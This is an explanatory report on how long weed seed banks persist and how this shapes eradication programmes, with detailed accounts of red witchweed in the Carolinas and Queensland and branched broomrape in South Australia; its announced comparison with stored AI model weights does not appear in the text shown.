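# Soil seed banks and dormant eggs as obstacles to eradicating invasive species, and whether stored AI weights pose the same problem

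## What a soil seed bank is and what eradication has to remove

A soil seed bank is all the living seed in or on the soil at a site. Field crews trying to eradicate an invasive plant can pull or spray the plants they find, but they can do very little about the seed except wait for it to germinate or die. Once crews kill every plant before it sets seed, the length of the programme depends on how long the seed already in the soil stays alive. Brooks and Setter (2012) start from this fact in *Soil seed bank longevity information for weed eradication target species*, which describes two programmes against tropical weeds in north Queensland. The end of this report covers whether stored copies of an AI model's weights, the file of numbers from which the model can be run, pose the same problem.

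### The terms

Eradication means removing every individual of a species, including dormant ones, from an area that the species is unlikely to re-enter. Most programmes face many separate infestations, and achieving this at a single infestation is called extirpation. Managers who have given up on eradication may settle for containment, which means stopping a weed from establishing beyond a set boundary. Seed will eventually cross that boundary, so even containment generally requires the ability to extirpate any plants that come up beyond it, as *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* points out.

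Eradication programmes have rarely found the full extent of an invasion, a step called delimitation, by the time they start, according to Panetta, Cacho and colleagues (2011) in *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes*. This makes an end date hard to forecast, because undiscovered infestations keep adding seed to the soil while crews reduce the known ones.

Eradication programmes class a known infestation as active if surveyors found plants there in the past 12 months, and as in monitoring if they found none. A return from monitoring to active, when a plant turns up again, is called a reversion. Both labels describe what surveyors saw above ground, so an infestation can enter monitoring with a lot of living seed still in the soil. Programmes therefore require a run of surveys without a find, called the monitoring period, before they declare a site free of the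 weed. Panetta (2007), in *Evaluation of weed eradication programs*, notes that weed eradication often takes ten years or more.

### Dormancy, persistence and bad years

A dormant seed or egg is alive but does not develop until particular conditions or signals release it. Persistence is how long some seeds or eggs at a site stay alive when no new ones arrive. Dormancy often explains persistence, but not always.

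Baskin and Baskin (2006), in *The natural history of soil seed banks of arable land*, count a seed as dormant if it fails to germinate within about 30 days across a range of test conditions. By that standard, many buried weed seeds in temperate regions go in and out of dormancy every year. Summer heat ends dormancy in the seeds of winter annuals, which then germinate in autumn if they have moisture and light. In some species, the cold of early winter makes the remaining seeds dormant again. Other species have a seed coat that keeps water out until a small gap in it opens, which can happen when digging brings the seed up to the warmer surface. Buried curly dock seeds lose their dormancy by the first autumn and do not regain it, yet some were alive after 80 years in the ground, presumably because they need light to germinate and had none.

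Dormancy helps a plant population survive bad years. Suppose an annual plant's seedlings each leave ten seeds in a good year and none in a drought. If all its seeds germinate at once, the population grows tenfold every good year and dies out in the first drought. If half the seeds instead stay in the soil each year, and for simplicity all of those survive, a good year multiplies the population by 5.5 (half the seeds leave ten each, and the other half are still there) and a drought halves it. After one good year and one drought, there are 2.75 times as many seeds as at the start. The population grows more slowly in good years but survives the drought. Something similar happens in the pastures of eastern Australia, where *Seedbanks and seedling emergence of saffron thistle* (2002) describes a thistle whose buried seeds lost their dormancy, regained it and lost it again within two years, and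 which generally germinates when conditions favour seedlings. For such a species, killing every plant before it seeds has much the same effect as a drought, because the dormant seeds are still in the soil.

Ecologists call a seed bank transient if every seed germinates or dies within a year of being shed, and persistent if some are still alive and ungerminated after that. *Weed seed banks* (2020), from Australia's Grains Research and Development Corporation (GRDC), reports that among Australian crop weeds, small-seeded species that scatter their seed widely had over 95% of it emerge in the first year. Caltrop, doublegee and other weeds with hard, woody seed coats kept a seed bank for at least three years. Emergence above 95% helps a farmer, but eradication also has to deal with the remaining seeds, which can still be numerous if the plants shed a large number.

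### How fast a seed bank runs down

Suppose that no new seed enters the soil. Write N(0) for the number of living seeds at the start and s for the share of seeds that survives each year. The expected number left after t years is then

N(t) = N(0) × s^t

A seed bank of 10 million seeds is plausible. Brooks and Setter report seedlings equivalent to 9,050 seeds per square metre from the soil of one Queensland infestation, and at that density 10 million seeds would occupy the area of about four tennis courts. If half the seeds are lost each year (s = 0.5), the expected number falls from 10 million to one after about 23 years. If 90% are lost each year (s = 0.1), this takes 7 years, and if only 10% are lost each year, it takes about 153.

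The number of seeds at the start affects how long the seed bank lasts much less than the share lost each year. Ten times as much seed adds a little over three years to the wait when half is lost each year, and one year when 90% is lost. Raising the yearly loss therefore helps a programme more than starting with a smaller seed bank would have.

When the expected number of living seeds has fallen to one, there is still roughly a 63% chance that at least one is alive, assuming seeds die independently of each other. Bringing that chance down to 1% takes about 30 years in the slower of the first two cases and 9 years in the faster.

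All of this assumes that no new seeds enter the soil. In the case where half the seeds are lost each year, about ten remain in year 20, and the programme looks nearly finished. If the crew then misses one plant and it sheds 100,000 seeds, the seed bank takes almost 17 more years to fall to one seed, which moves the end from year 23 to about year 37. The same mistake in year one would have delayed the end by less than two weeks, because 100,000 seeds add little to the millions already in the soil. A missed plant therefore causes the longest delay late in the programme, when few plants are left to find and crews have found almost nothing for years.

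Panetta and colleagues call the emergence of seedlings a "double-edged sword". Each seedling leaves one fewer seed in the soil, so emergence helps eradication if a crew kills the plant before it sets seed. If the crew arrives after that, it has a new seed bank to deal with.

The formula assumes that s is the same every year. This can work as a rough average, but losses can vary widely from year to year. Castanon reports that seed banks in Nebraska fell to 5% of their original density over five years in which no weed could set seed, an average loss of about 45% a year. *The factors influencing weed seed longevity in buried packet trials*, by Brooks, Warren and Brazier, reports on parthenium weed seed followed for ten years in Queensland. Of the seed buried 2.5 cm deep, 36.8% was alive after one year, 35.0% after two, 17.9% after four, 11.8% after five and 0.1% after seven. The loss was 63%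 in the first year, 5% in the second, and about 90% a year between years five and seven. Survival of seed on the surface fell to 0.3% within a year.

Some of that unevenness is sampling noise (the 2.5 cm figure rises to 0.6% at ten years), but some is probably real, since wet and dry years differ and so do individual seeds. If the frailer seeds die first, the survivors are hardier than the original population, and a forecast based on the first year's loss will give an end date that is too early.

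### Measuring persistence

Managers need to estimate how long seeds persist in the soil before they can say how long an eradication programme will run. Researchers have four main ways to estimate this, and none is good enough alone.

The most direct way to track a seed bank is to take soil cores from the infestation year after year. Researchers either sieve out the seeds and count them, or keep the soil moist in a glasshouse and count the seedlings. The glasshouse count misses any seed that stays dormant. Sieving catches those seeds but is slow, and when seeds are minute, the count depends on how diligent the person sieving is. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, adds that cores give only a snapshot and that no sampling protocol suits every study.

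A single count of a seed bank can mislead. Brooks and Setter report counts for limnocharis, a water weed, in a Queensland stream. Forty samples held 623 seeds in 2003, 358 in 2005 and 1,252 in 2006, although crews had no confirmed record of new seed after November 2003. Silt levels at the site varied and the 2006 cores hit richer patches, so the seed bank had presumably not tripled. In 2010 the count dropped to 8, and Brooks and Setter sensibly declined to read much into it until later samples confirmed the fall.

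Field control records take almost no extra work, because programmes log every visit anyway. If crews have prevented all seeding, the number of years an infestation stays active shows how long its seed keeps producing plants, and a programme with dozens of infestations gets dozens of estimates. But a seedling in year eight may have come from old seed or from a plant that someone missed in year five, and nobody can tell which from the record. Crews also skip visits, and programmes redraw their reporting units. The worst problem for planning is that the records become informative only after years of work, long after the decision to start.

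The quick option is the controlled ageing test, in which laboratory staff hold seed at 45°C and 65% relative humidity, take out batches at intervals, and count the days until viability drops to 50%. Long, Panetta and colleagues (2008), in *Seed Persistence in the Field May Be Predicted by Laboratory-Controlled Aging*, tested 13 Queensland weeds this way and matched the results to three classes of field persistence. Fewer than 20 days suggests a transient seed bank, gone within a year. From 20 to 50 days suggests persistence for one to three years, and more than 50 days suggests over three years.

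The top class is the problem for eradication because it groups weeds that last four years with weeds that last forty. A higher score within that class does not reliably mean a longer life in the soil. Brooks, Brazier and Warren, in *Estimating tropical weed seed longevity with a laboratory test*, ran the test at a slightly lower humidity, 60%, and compared it with burial trials. Rubber vine took 125 days to lose half its viability, but its buried seed was all dead after three years. The sedge *Cyperus aromaticus* took only 82 days, yet some of its buried seed was alive after 15 years. Results for most of the other species broadly agreed with the field trials, but all three species that the test rated as transient lasted longer than a year when buried. Underestimating longevity is the more dangerous error, since a programme that trusted the test would stop too soon. Brooks and colleagues still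 think the test is useful for a newly arrived weed about which nothing is known, but warn against relying on it alone.

That leaves burial, which is slow but has long been the standard method. Researchers put a known number of seeds in permeable packets, bury them at set depths, and dig some up periodically to see how many are alive. Because no seed can enter or leave a packet, the decline is easy to measure. It may be faster than in natural soil, though, since crowding seeds together makes fungal attack more likely, and the pipes that hold the packets in some trials may collect moisture at the base. Getting enough seed can also be a problem. Researchers in Queensland were reluctant to grow mikania vine for this purpose because its seeds disperse on the wind.

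Burial trials also test too few seeds to show that a seed bank is empty, though they can show that it has become small relative to what it was. In the Queensland trials that included parthenium weed, most packets held 50 seeds, and researchers retrieved four packets at a time for each combination of soil, ground cover and depth. If all 200 of those seeds are dead, the true survival rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. In a field that started with 10 million seeds, that would leave 150,000 alive.

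The botanist W. J. Beal buried seed of 23 species in 1879, and Baskin and Baskin report that 32 seeds of moth mullein germinated after 120 years and grew into normal plants. A trial in Fairbanks, Alaska, gives more detail on how species differ. In 1984 researchers buried seed of 17 weed species there in mesh bags, at depths of 2 and 15 cm, and recovered bags eight times, the last after 19.7 years. Conn, Beattie and Blanchard (2017) tested the seed by germinating it and by staining it with tetrazolium, which colours living tissue. They report the results in *Seed viability and dormancy of 17 weed species after 19.7 years*, a paper first printed in 2006.

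By the end of the study, all the seed of five species was dead, including wild oat and quackgrass. Some seed of the other twelve was still alive, including 0.1% in corn spurry, 1.6% in common chickweed, 3.0% in common lambsquarters and 62.2% in American dragonhead. Burial depth significantly affected the decline in only four species. The subarctic cold did not lengthen the seed's life. In most species, less than 4% of the living seed was dormant by then, which fits the point about curly dock, but in American dragonhead all of it was.

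Conn and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the decline, which is the formula above in another form. Their end points alone give a yearly loss of about 30% for corn spurry, 16% for lambsquarters and a little over 2% for dragonhead. At those rates, 10 million seeds would fall to an expected one after roughly 46, 90 and 670 years respectively. The last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it extends 20 years of data over several centuries and assumes a constant rate, which the parthenium trial gives good reason to doubt. Even so, an eradication programme could not plan to keep going until the seeds of a weed like dragonhead had all died.

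## Witchweed in the Carolinas and in Queensland

An eradication programme can empty the seed banks of some weeds faster than the seeds would die on their own. Red witchweed (*Striga asiatica*) is a parasite on the roots of corn, sugarcane and other grasses, and its seeds lie dormant until chemicals from a host's roots reach them. Crews can also make the seeds germinate with a gas, or with a crop that witchweed cannot live on, and the seedlings then starve. Two programmes have relied on this. One, in North and South Carolina, began in the 1950s and has cleared more than 99% of the infested land but has not finished. The other, near Mackay in Queensland, began after witchweed was discovered there in 2013 and may finish first.

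### Life cycle

A witchweed plant stands 6 to 12 inches tall and can produce up to 50,000 seeds, according to *Witchweed Eradication Program in North and South Carolina* (2020), an assessment by the US agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). *Ding Dong the Witch Is (Nearly) Dead* (Smith, Birch and Vitelli, 2025) cites an older estimate of up to half a million. The seeds are as fine as dust, and they spread by wind, by water and in soil stuck to tractors.

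A seed this small holds too little food for the seedling to establish on its own, so the seedling dies unless it attaches to a host root within a few days. After a conditioning period of 7 to 14 days, the seed germinates only in response to strigolactones, chemicals that the roots of nearby potential hosts release into the soil. The seedling's root grows towards the source and fuses with the host's root, and the witchweed then draws water, minerals and sugar from the host. Branched broomrape, a related parasite, has a similar life cycle.

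Witchweed attaches to its host underground, where surveyors can't see it. It flowers about two weeks after it emerges and then forms seed pods, according to APHIS's *Witchweed*. Smith and colleagues say it germinates, sets seed and dies in about three weeks, though they are probably counting from emergence. Either way, crews have little time to find a plant before it adds to the seed bank.

Witchweed's hosts include corn, sorghum, rice, sugarcane, crabgrass and several other common grasses, so a field may still have hosts after a farmer stops growing corn. A field with no hosts can go for years without a witchweed plant and still contain plenty of living seed. A survey that finds no witchweed is therefore weak evidence that the seed is gone, unless a host was growing there at the time.

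Bebawi, Eplee and colleagues studied how long buried seed survives in *Longevity of witchweed (Striga asiatica) seed* (1984). According to Smith and colleagues' summary of the results, seed at a depth of 152 cm lasted up to 14 years, and seed at 30 cm lasted less than nine. The shallower figure matters more on a farm, since ploughs come nowhere near 152 cm. Official estimates are longer. APHIS gives up to 15 years, and the North Carolina agriculture department (NCDA&CS) gives more than 20 in its *Plant Industry Division Annual Report 2024* (2024).

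These estimates may be too long for warm, wet soils. *Longevity of Striga seeds reconsidered* (2003) describes a field study in Benin of purple witchweed, a close relative, in which the share of seeds able to germinate approached zero by the end of the 1995 rainy season. Seeds in pots of moist soil also died off. Purple witchweed is a different species, and even a tiny share can be many seeds when a single plant sheds tens of thousands. But the study suggests that a site's climate affects how long a programme there has to run.

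### The Carolinas programme

Nobody knows how witchweed reached the United States. *Overview and status of the witchweed (Striga asiatica) eradication program* (Iverson, Westbrooks and colleagues, 2011) dates the first detection to July 1956, in a corn field in Columbus County, North Carolina, while APHIS dates it to 1955. Congress began funding work against the weed in 1957. Officials feared it would spread to the Midwestern corn belt, because it often cuts corn yields by more than 30% and can destroy a whole crop.

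Sources differ on how much land witchweed infested. Iverson and colleagues give over 432,000 acres, and APHIS's *Optimizing Pest Management* (2025) gives 440,226. The agency's 2020 assessment gives 494,000 acres in 1956 and a cumulative 419,637 acres by 1983. Those two figures cannot both be right, since a cumulative total cannot be smaller than the area infested earlier. The figures in the low 400,000s probably count every acre where the weed was ever found, not the area infested at any one time. By any of these figures, the programme has cleared more than 99% of the infested land.

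The work begins with surveys, which crews carry out between May and October on foot, in vehicles and on horseback. They search land with no known witchweed, the edges of known infestations, the infested fields themselves, and fields already released from quarantine. In 2009, half a century into the programme, crews surveyed 87,355 acres. About 33,400 of those were released fields, twice the area they surveyed on infested properties.

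Quarantine keeps people from spreading the seed. Federal rules cover soil, hay, root crops, used farm machinery and many other things that might carry it. Nobody may move these out of the regulated area until they receive any required treatment, such as washing, steam-cleaning or fumigation with methyl bromide.

Crews also have to stop existing plants from seeding. In 1959 the only herbicide they could use on witchweed in corn was 2,4-D. Paraquat followed a few years later, and several others after 1964. In broad-leaved crops such as soybean and tobacco, crews use herbicides to kill the grasses that witchweed could feed on. If a plant already has brown seed pods, they pull it up, bag it, destroy the seed and fumigate the spot where it stood.

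These measures prevent new seed but leave the old seed in the soil. To destroy the old seed, the programme uses a tractor-drawn blade to inject the soil with ethylene, a gas that ripening fruit gives off. Conditioned witchweed seeds then germinate without a host and die within days, which is called suicidal germination. On land that crews will have to weed by hand, the programme's manual recommends injecting ethylene in the first two weeks of June, before the seedlings can attach to a host.

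Some crops have much the same effect. A false host is a plant whose roots make witchweed germinate but cannot feed the seedling. The manual, as APHIS reproduces it, gives a depletion rate for each option. The last column below is calculated from the decline formula, using that rate as the yearly loss and starting from 10 million seeds.

| Treatment | Can witchweed live on it? | Seed depleted | Years from 10 million seeds to one |
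|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene, correctly applied | No | 90% | 7 |
| Cotton | No | 90% | 7 |
| Tobacco | No | 80% | 10 |
| Corn | Yes | 70% | 13 |
| Soybean | No | 55% | 20 |
| Fallow | No | 30% or more | up to 45 |

The case for forced germination is that it would take 7 years instead of 45. The rates behind these figures are rough, and ethylene reaches 90% only when the soil is warm and moist enough. Seeds that are not yet conditioned, or that the gas does not reach, survive the treatment. Corn works better than soybean, but only if crews kill every witchweed plant that comes up on it.

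### The last thousand acres

In December 2010 the Weed Science Society of America issued a press release titled *50-Year War against Witchweed May Be Nearing its Final Skirmish*. Alan Tasker, who managed the federal noxious weed programme, said in Hobby Farms' *Taking Control of Witchweed* that about 2,000 acres remained and that the programme was "99 percent of the way there".

Progress since then has been slow. The table shows the acres that officials classed as infested. The earliest row comes from APHIS's 2020 assessment and the 2018 row from NCDA&CS's *Witchweed Eradication Project*. The next two rows come from APHIS's draft maps, *2023 Witchweed Regulated Areas* and *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area*, and the last from North Carolina's annual report.

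| Count | North Carolina | South Carolina | Both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | 1,141 | 130 | 1,271 |
| December 2018 | 1,119 | no figure | no figure |
| November 2023 | 1,099 | 246 | 1,345 |
| July 2024 | 970 | 212 | 1,182 |
| End of 2024 | 941 | no figure | no figure |

The total infested area fell by 89 acres, or 7%, between about 2015 and July 2024, but that change may be measurement error. North Carolina's own figure for 2023 is 1,004 acres, 95 fewer than the federal map shows for the state in November of that year, and this gap is larger than the nine-year fall in the total. APHIS also gives a total of 1,140 acres for the end of the 2015 season. If that is the better starting point, the infested area had grown slightly by 2024.

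In July 2024 another 1,349 acres counted as released but still under survey. Together with the infested land, these acres equal the 2,530 regulated acres in a Federal Order that APHIS (2024) issued that month. The newest federal figure, for the end of September 2025, is also 2,530 acres. APHIS probably repeated the regulated acreage from the year before, because the land has changed since then. North Carolina alone removed 247 released acres from its programme during 2024 and, by its own count, finished the year with 941 infested and 801 released acres.

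Part of the delay comes from how the programme classifies land. North Carolina scores each field in points and counts it as infested until it reaches 5, when it is released. Crews keep checking released fields until the state terminates them, apparently at 10 points. Terminated fields need no more surveys or treatment. At the end of 2024, only four of the 941 infested acres scored below 1, while 315 were within a point of release. Crews have therefore probably found no witchweed for some time on much of the land still classed as infested.

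Land takes a long time to qualify for release. At the end of 2023, 372 infested acres were within one point of release, but the state's totals imply that only a net 40 to 70 acres moved from infested to released over the following year.

The weed also keeps turning up in new places. Sampson County had no infested acres in December 2018 and 80 in 2023. In 2024 crews found a new four-acre field in Bladen County, and APHIS reports four new or reinfested acres in the year to September 2025. These finds are small, but each restarts the process with fresh seed in the ground. APHIS attributes the year-to-year swings to the seed's long life and its need for a host. A field can look clean through several years of soybean and tobacco, then produce witchweed when the farmer goes back to corn.

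Effort has fallen faster than the infestation. North Carolina crews surveyed about 57,200 acres in 2015 and 25,522 in 2024, and the area they treated fell from 1,873 acres to 352. Over roughly the same period, the state's infested area fell by less than a fifth. Some of the decline in effort is reasonable, since a programme with fewer released fields has less to check and a field close to release may need little treatment. But NCDA&CS reports that 2024 was the first time in almost three years that the programme was fully staffed, with three field workers, ten seasonal workers and a few others. That year a storm dropped about 15 inches of rain, which may have washed seed onto new land and kept crews out of the fields for more than a week. That is a significant delay because witchweed can shed seed about three weeks after it emerges.

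### Queensland's treatments

Witchweed was first recorded in Australia in July 2013, on a sugarcane farm in the Mackay region. Two years of searching found it on eight neighbouring properties, and investigators concluded that it had spread mainly in soil moved by people. *The witch hunt continues* (Smith, Bowditch and colleagues, 2023) describes six of the properties as cane farms and two as cattle farms that used to grow cane. The quarantine covered about 124 hectares (307 acres), of which a net area of roughly 7 hectares was initially infested.

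In February 2015 governments and farming bodies agreed to share the A$5.8 million cost of a ten-year plan. Biosecurity Queensland's *Prevention and Control Program for Red Witchweed* (2016) refers to a treatment phase of three years, but treatment lasted about ten.

The programme's main tool was a continual crop of soybean. Soybean is only a middling false host on the Carolinas list, but its roots reach more seeds the longer they live and spread through the soil. Its serious drawback is that witchweed seedlings die on its roots without coming up, so crews can't tell from a field of soybean whether living seed remains. They therefore planted rows of corn among the soybean, because any witchweed that attaches to corn emerges where people can see it.

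Witchweed can grow to seed on corn, so crews searched the corn rows every 5 to 10 days. They walked infested paddocks generally every 5 to 14 days, along lines 2 to 3 metres apart, and kept to the shorter interval from December to May, when most plants emerge. The plants are small and easy to miss, so a second chance to find them before they shed seed helps a lot. If a plant takes three weeks to shed seed, a crew that comes every 10 days has at least two chances to find it, while a crew that comes every 14 days may have only one.

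Crews also injected ethylene into the soil with a hand-held injector or behind a tractor. When they found a new plant, they burned it and spread dazomet, a powdered fumigant, on the soil surface at that spot. In local trials, three yearly applications of dazomet reduced the share of living seed to 5%, an average loss of about 63% a year. Where crews could use neither host crops nor fumigants, they kept the ground free of possible hosts by spraying regularly. This reduced the share of living seed to 28% after three years, a loss of about 35% a year. The Carolinas manual gives a roughly similar rate, 30% or more, for fallow land, where nothing stimulates the seed to germinate.

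### The 100-point score

Queensland uses its own points score to decide when to release a paddock from quarantine. Each treatment and survey earns points, and those that contribute most to eradication earn the most. A paddock can be released at 100 points, but its score returns to zero if anyone finds a witchweed plant there.

This differs from a monitoring period that only counts years, which would treat a year of soybean, ethylene and weekly surveys the same as a year in which nobody does anything. The year of active work removes far more seed and gives crews more chances to find any that survives. However, the score mostly measures what crews have done, while the number of seeds left also depends on how many there were at the start. Two paddocks can both reach 100 points even if one started with a hundred times as much seed.

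Smith and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the score works. One is a 1992 review, which found that witchweed later turned up on fewer than 1% of the US sites released through this procedure. At that rate, witchweed would return to at most one or two of the 154 released sites on the APHIS map of July 2024. But the land still in the Carolinas programme has been the slowest to clear, so witchweed may return there more often than it did on the sites in the 1992 review.

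The other comes from canisters of witchweed seed that staff buried in 2016 at five depths in paddocks on each infested property. The buried seed got the same treatments as the field. When a block reached 100 points, staff dug up some of the canisters and tested the seed left in them. By 31 March 2025 the number of living seeds had fallen by 99.98%.

The 2023 paper reports that the seed bank fell by 94% after eight years of treatment. To reach 99.98% in under two more years, it would have had to shrink a further 300-fold, much faster than any of the treatments works. The two figures probably describe different sets of canisters. If the later one draws mainly on paddocks that had reached 100 points, it comes from the best-treated ground and may not hold for the rest.

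Even if the 99.98% figure is accurate, a paddock that began with 10 million seeds would still have about 2,000 left. A programme can stop treating land with that few seeds, but it has to keep monitoring it.

### The paddock that nobody had treated

The number of finds declined steadily for several years. But in January 2024, a dense infestation was found during a routine survey of one of the eight properties. The infested paddock, which was next to a quarantined one, had no earlier record of witchweed, and crews had never treated its soil. All the plants were immature, and crews destroyed them at once. They followed up with a year of herbicide, ethylene, dazomet and soybean, but another 14 plants came up in February and March 2025.

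Persistence alone cannot explain this dense infestation, which needed a lot of seed. Either earlier plants had shed the seed there unnoticed, or it arrived in soil from next door. In both cases, the program had failed to delimit the infestation more than ten years after the first find, on a property that crews visited constantly. The points score could not have prevented this, because a paddock outside the system has no score. The buried canisters could not have revealed it either, because they measure decline only where the treatments happen.

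Luckily, the survey found the plants before they had seed pods, so the crews had to deal only with seed already in the soil. A few weeks' delay could have added millions of seeds.

### Ten years of proof, or four

The Queensland programme aimed to eradicate witchweed by 30 June 2025. By March that year it had released 122.2 hectares, or 98% of the quarantined land, and 2.2 hectares were still under treatment. On 6 June the programme's national management group approved another year of work. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2025) describes this work as final eradication activities and surveys to prove the weed is gone.

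The programme calls its monitoring period "proof of freedom". Following the US model, Smith and colleagues set it at ten years for each paddock from the date of release, during which periodic surveys must find no witchweed. Officials then treat the paddock like any other farmland.

In June 2026 the management group approved a plan for this last phase. The plan runs from 2026 to June 2030 on a shared budget of A$670,518, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2026). Most of the land will not reach ten years after release by June 2030. Only paddocks released by June 2020 could, and by 2023 the programme had released 51% of its paddocks. The rest will have had about seven years at most, and the last 2.2 hectares no more than about five.

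State law may cover the difference. Queensland's earlier control programme for Mackay, which gave officers the power to enter and treat land, expired on 30 June 2026, as did the Queensland Government's companion *Red witchweed surveillance program*. The government's replacement, the *Red witchweed prevention and control program*, runs from 18 November 2026 to 17 November 2036. If the last paddock leaves quarantine before the new programme starts, those dates cover almost all of the paddock's ten-year term, and perhaps more. One plausible reading is that the national partners will pay until 2030 and Queensland will keep the power to survey, at its own expense, until every paddock has had its full term.

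That reading is a guess. The 2026 communiqué does not mention the ten-year period, and the 2016 state programme also ran for ten years, so the length of the new programme may only be standard practice. The partners may instead have decided that a shorter period is enough.

A shorter period could be defensible, depending on what grows on the land. Suppose a paddock with 2,000 living seeds goes back under a host crop such as sugarcane, and the crop depletes the seed bank by 70% a year, the Carolinas figure for corn. About 16 seeds would be left after four years, and almost certainly none after ten. But nearly 2,000 seeds would have germinated in the first four years, and if even a small share of them produced plants, regular surveys would very likely have found one. Four clean years under cane would therefore be good evidence. They would be much weaker evidence if the paddock had no hosts,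 or if the surveys were too far apart to catch a plant that is gone in three weeks.

### Why Queensland may finish first

Smith and colleagues expect their Queensland programme to be the first in the world to eradicate red witchweed. If they are right, the main reason will be that the infestation was small. The weed was on eight adjoining properties at Mackay, and the Carolinas programme has dealt with about 1,400 times as much land as Queensland quarantined. In the Carolinas, the weed had probably been spreading for years before anyone identified it, and it was eventually found in 38 counties.

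A small area also made intensive work affordable. The original budget was about A$47,000 per hectare of quarantined land. At that rate, clearing all 432,000 acres that witchweed ever infested in the Carolinas would have cost around A$8 billion. The comparison is crude because it uses a budget rather than actual spending and ignores the economies of scale in large programmes, but no government would have paid for people to walk that much land every week or two.

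Queensland also benefited from American experience. The Carolinas programme started in 1959 with one suitable herbicide and no way to make seeds germinate. The Mackay programme had ethylene to make them germinate, a points procedure and a model for its monitoring period from the beginning, all developed or already in use in the United States.

None of this guarantees eradication. The Carolinas programme also had only a small fraction of its infested land left when people began to predict eradication, and the January 2024 infestation showed that the Mackay programme could still be wrong about where the weed was. The Mackay programme has the advantage that its crews already walk the neighbouring paddocks, so such a mistake is easy to correct.

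The land classed as infested in the Carolinas had shrunk to 1,182 acres by July 2024, about four times the area that Queensland quarantined. Clearing it at the Mackay rate would cost roughly A$22 million. But the land is split among 92 sites in seven counties, many of them on working farms, and a crew driving between them cannot easily visit each one every ten days.

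## Branched broomrape in South Australia

Branched broomrape is a root parasite whose seed, like witchweed's, stays dormant until a host's roots are nearby. South Australia began trying to eradicate it in 1992. The national government and the other states joined in 2001, and they all gave up in 2011. The programme's manager, Philip Warren, wrote a history of it for the state's primary industries department, *Branched Broomrape Eradication Program 1992-2011*. He puts the spending at around A$42 million and calls the programme well funded.

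### From 16 sites to 852 paddocks

The 1992 find was on farmland near Bowhill in the Murray Mallee, a low-rainfall district east of Adelaide. The state fumigated the ground with methyl bromide and monitored it. Crews treated several more small outbreaks the same way between 1994 and 1997. In the spring of 1999, governments paid for a wide survey, and the known infestation grew sevenfold.

| Date | Known infested sites or paddocks | Properties |
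|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | 16 | 10 |
| Spring 1999 | 116 | 55 |
| Spring 2000 | 236 | 130 |
| 2010 | 824 | 294 |
| 2011 | 852 | no figure |

Broomrape spreads slowly without human help, so the early jumps must mostly reflect better searching. The 1999 survey also showed that grazing animals and herbicides could hide the weed, so an infested paddock could look clean.

The state declared a quarantine area in November 1999, and ministers made eradication a national goal in March 2001. From 2002 the programme had about A$4.2 million a year. Every spring, around 17 teams of two searched all the paddocks in the quarantine area and some outside it, covering about 7,800 paddocks and 350,000 hectares. The infestations lay within an area of roughly 70 by 70 km, but crews found new ones there every year. The programme never finished mapping the full extent of the infestation, and the quarantine area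 reached its greatest size in January 2012, after governments had decided to stop the eradication effort.

### Killing the host instead of the weed

Branched broomrape lives on broad-leaved plants and cannot live on grasses. Tests in South Australia found more than 80 hosts, including carrots, canola and pasture legumes. In the field, crews found it mostly on Cretan weed, a daisy that is common on sandy ground.

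The parasite spends most of its life underground. A pale, leafless shoot comes up in spring and sets seed within a few days, so by the time someone finds a plant, it is usually too late to spray it. Farmers had to kill the hosts after the broomrape had attached to them but before its shoots emerged. They had a couple of weeks to do this, and the programme's researchers built a model that used temperature and autumn rain to predict when that period would begin.

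Removing the hosts was easy in cereal crops, because farmers already spray broad-leaved weeds there. It was harder in pasture, where any herbicide that removed the hosts also tended to remove the legumes that farmers wanted for their livestock. Panetta, Cacho and colleagues (2011) report in *Branched Broomrape and Siam Weed* that most reversions happened in the pasture years of a crop rotation.

Unlike the witchweed programmes, which could use ethylene, the broomrape programme had no practical way to destroy the seed over a large area. Methyl bromide worked, but fumigating 40 hectares in 2003 and 2004 cost around A$0.7 million, or A$17,500 a hectare. At that price, treating the 7,535 hectares known to be infested by 2010 would have cost about A$130 million. Dazomet and pine oil were cheaper but less effective. In 2008 crews treated 330 hectares with one or the other for A$1.19 million. Dazomet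 reduced the seed by up to 75%, and pine oil by only 30%. Treating all the infested land once at that price would have cost A$27 million and left at least a quarter of the seed alive.

That left waiting for the old seed to die.

### Seven years plus five

PIRSA's *Compendium of branched broomrape research* (2014) describes a two-stage rule for releasing land from quarantine. After seven consecutive years without any broomrape plants, a paddock became "provisional" and the programme eased the restrictions on it. After five more consecutive years in which no plant set seed, the paddock became eligible for release. The property stayed in quarantine until all its paddocks were eligible.

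The rule was more lenient in the last five years than in the first seven. If a plant came up in year nine, the paddock kept its provisional status as long as the farmer killed the plant before it set seed. Otherwise, the paddock went back to year one. Later accounts of the programme describe a simpler and stricter rule that required 12 years of surveys without a find.

To check whether a treated plant had left living seed, staff collected seed from it, added GR24 (a synthetic version of the signal that host roots give off) and counted how many seeds germinated. If none of about 100 seeds germinated, the test would show that no more than 5% were viable. Lowering that limit to 1% took about 500 seeds.

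Provisional status also had a political purpose. Warren writes that without visible progress, the community would have become reluctant to support such a long programme.

When the programme started, there was little evidence about how many years to require. One handbook gave 13 years for branched broomrape without citing a source. In a field study of a related species, seed viability fell below 1% after 12 years.

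### How often broomrape came back

By 2010 the programme had ten years of survey records, which the statistician Ray Correll used to measure the chance of reversion. For each survey year, he grouped paddocks by the number of years since broomrape was last found there and counted how many had it again. He kept the survey years separate because finds were falling everywhere, and pooling the years would have mixed that general decline with the effect of time since the last find.

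| Years since last find | Reverted in 2005 | Share | Reverted in 2009 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 of 93 | 38% | 16 of 94 | 17% |
| 2 | 63 of 306 | 21% | 11 of 102 | 11% |
| 3 | 4 of 51 | 8% | 6 of 130 | 5% |
| 4 | 8 of 113 | 7% | 4 of 89 | 4% |
| 5 | 16 of 107 | 15% | 0 of 33 | 0% |
| 6 | 3 of 23 | 13% | 4 of 177 | 2% |
| 7 | – | – | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| 8 | – | – | 1 of 82 | 1% |
| 9 | – | – | 1 of 84 | 1% |
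| 10 | – | – | 0 of 14 | 0% |

Reversion became rarer the longer a paddock had been clear. It also became rarer between 2005 and 2009 among paddocks that had been clear for the same length of time. Correll took this second decline as a strong sign that the soil held less seed, because farmers had managed the land in much the same way throughout.

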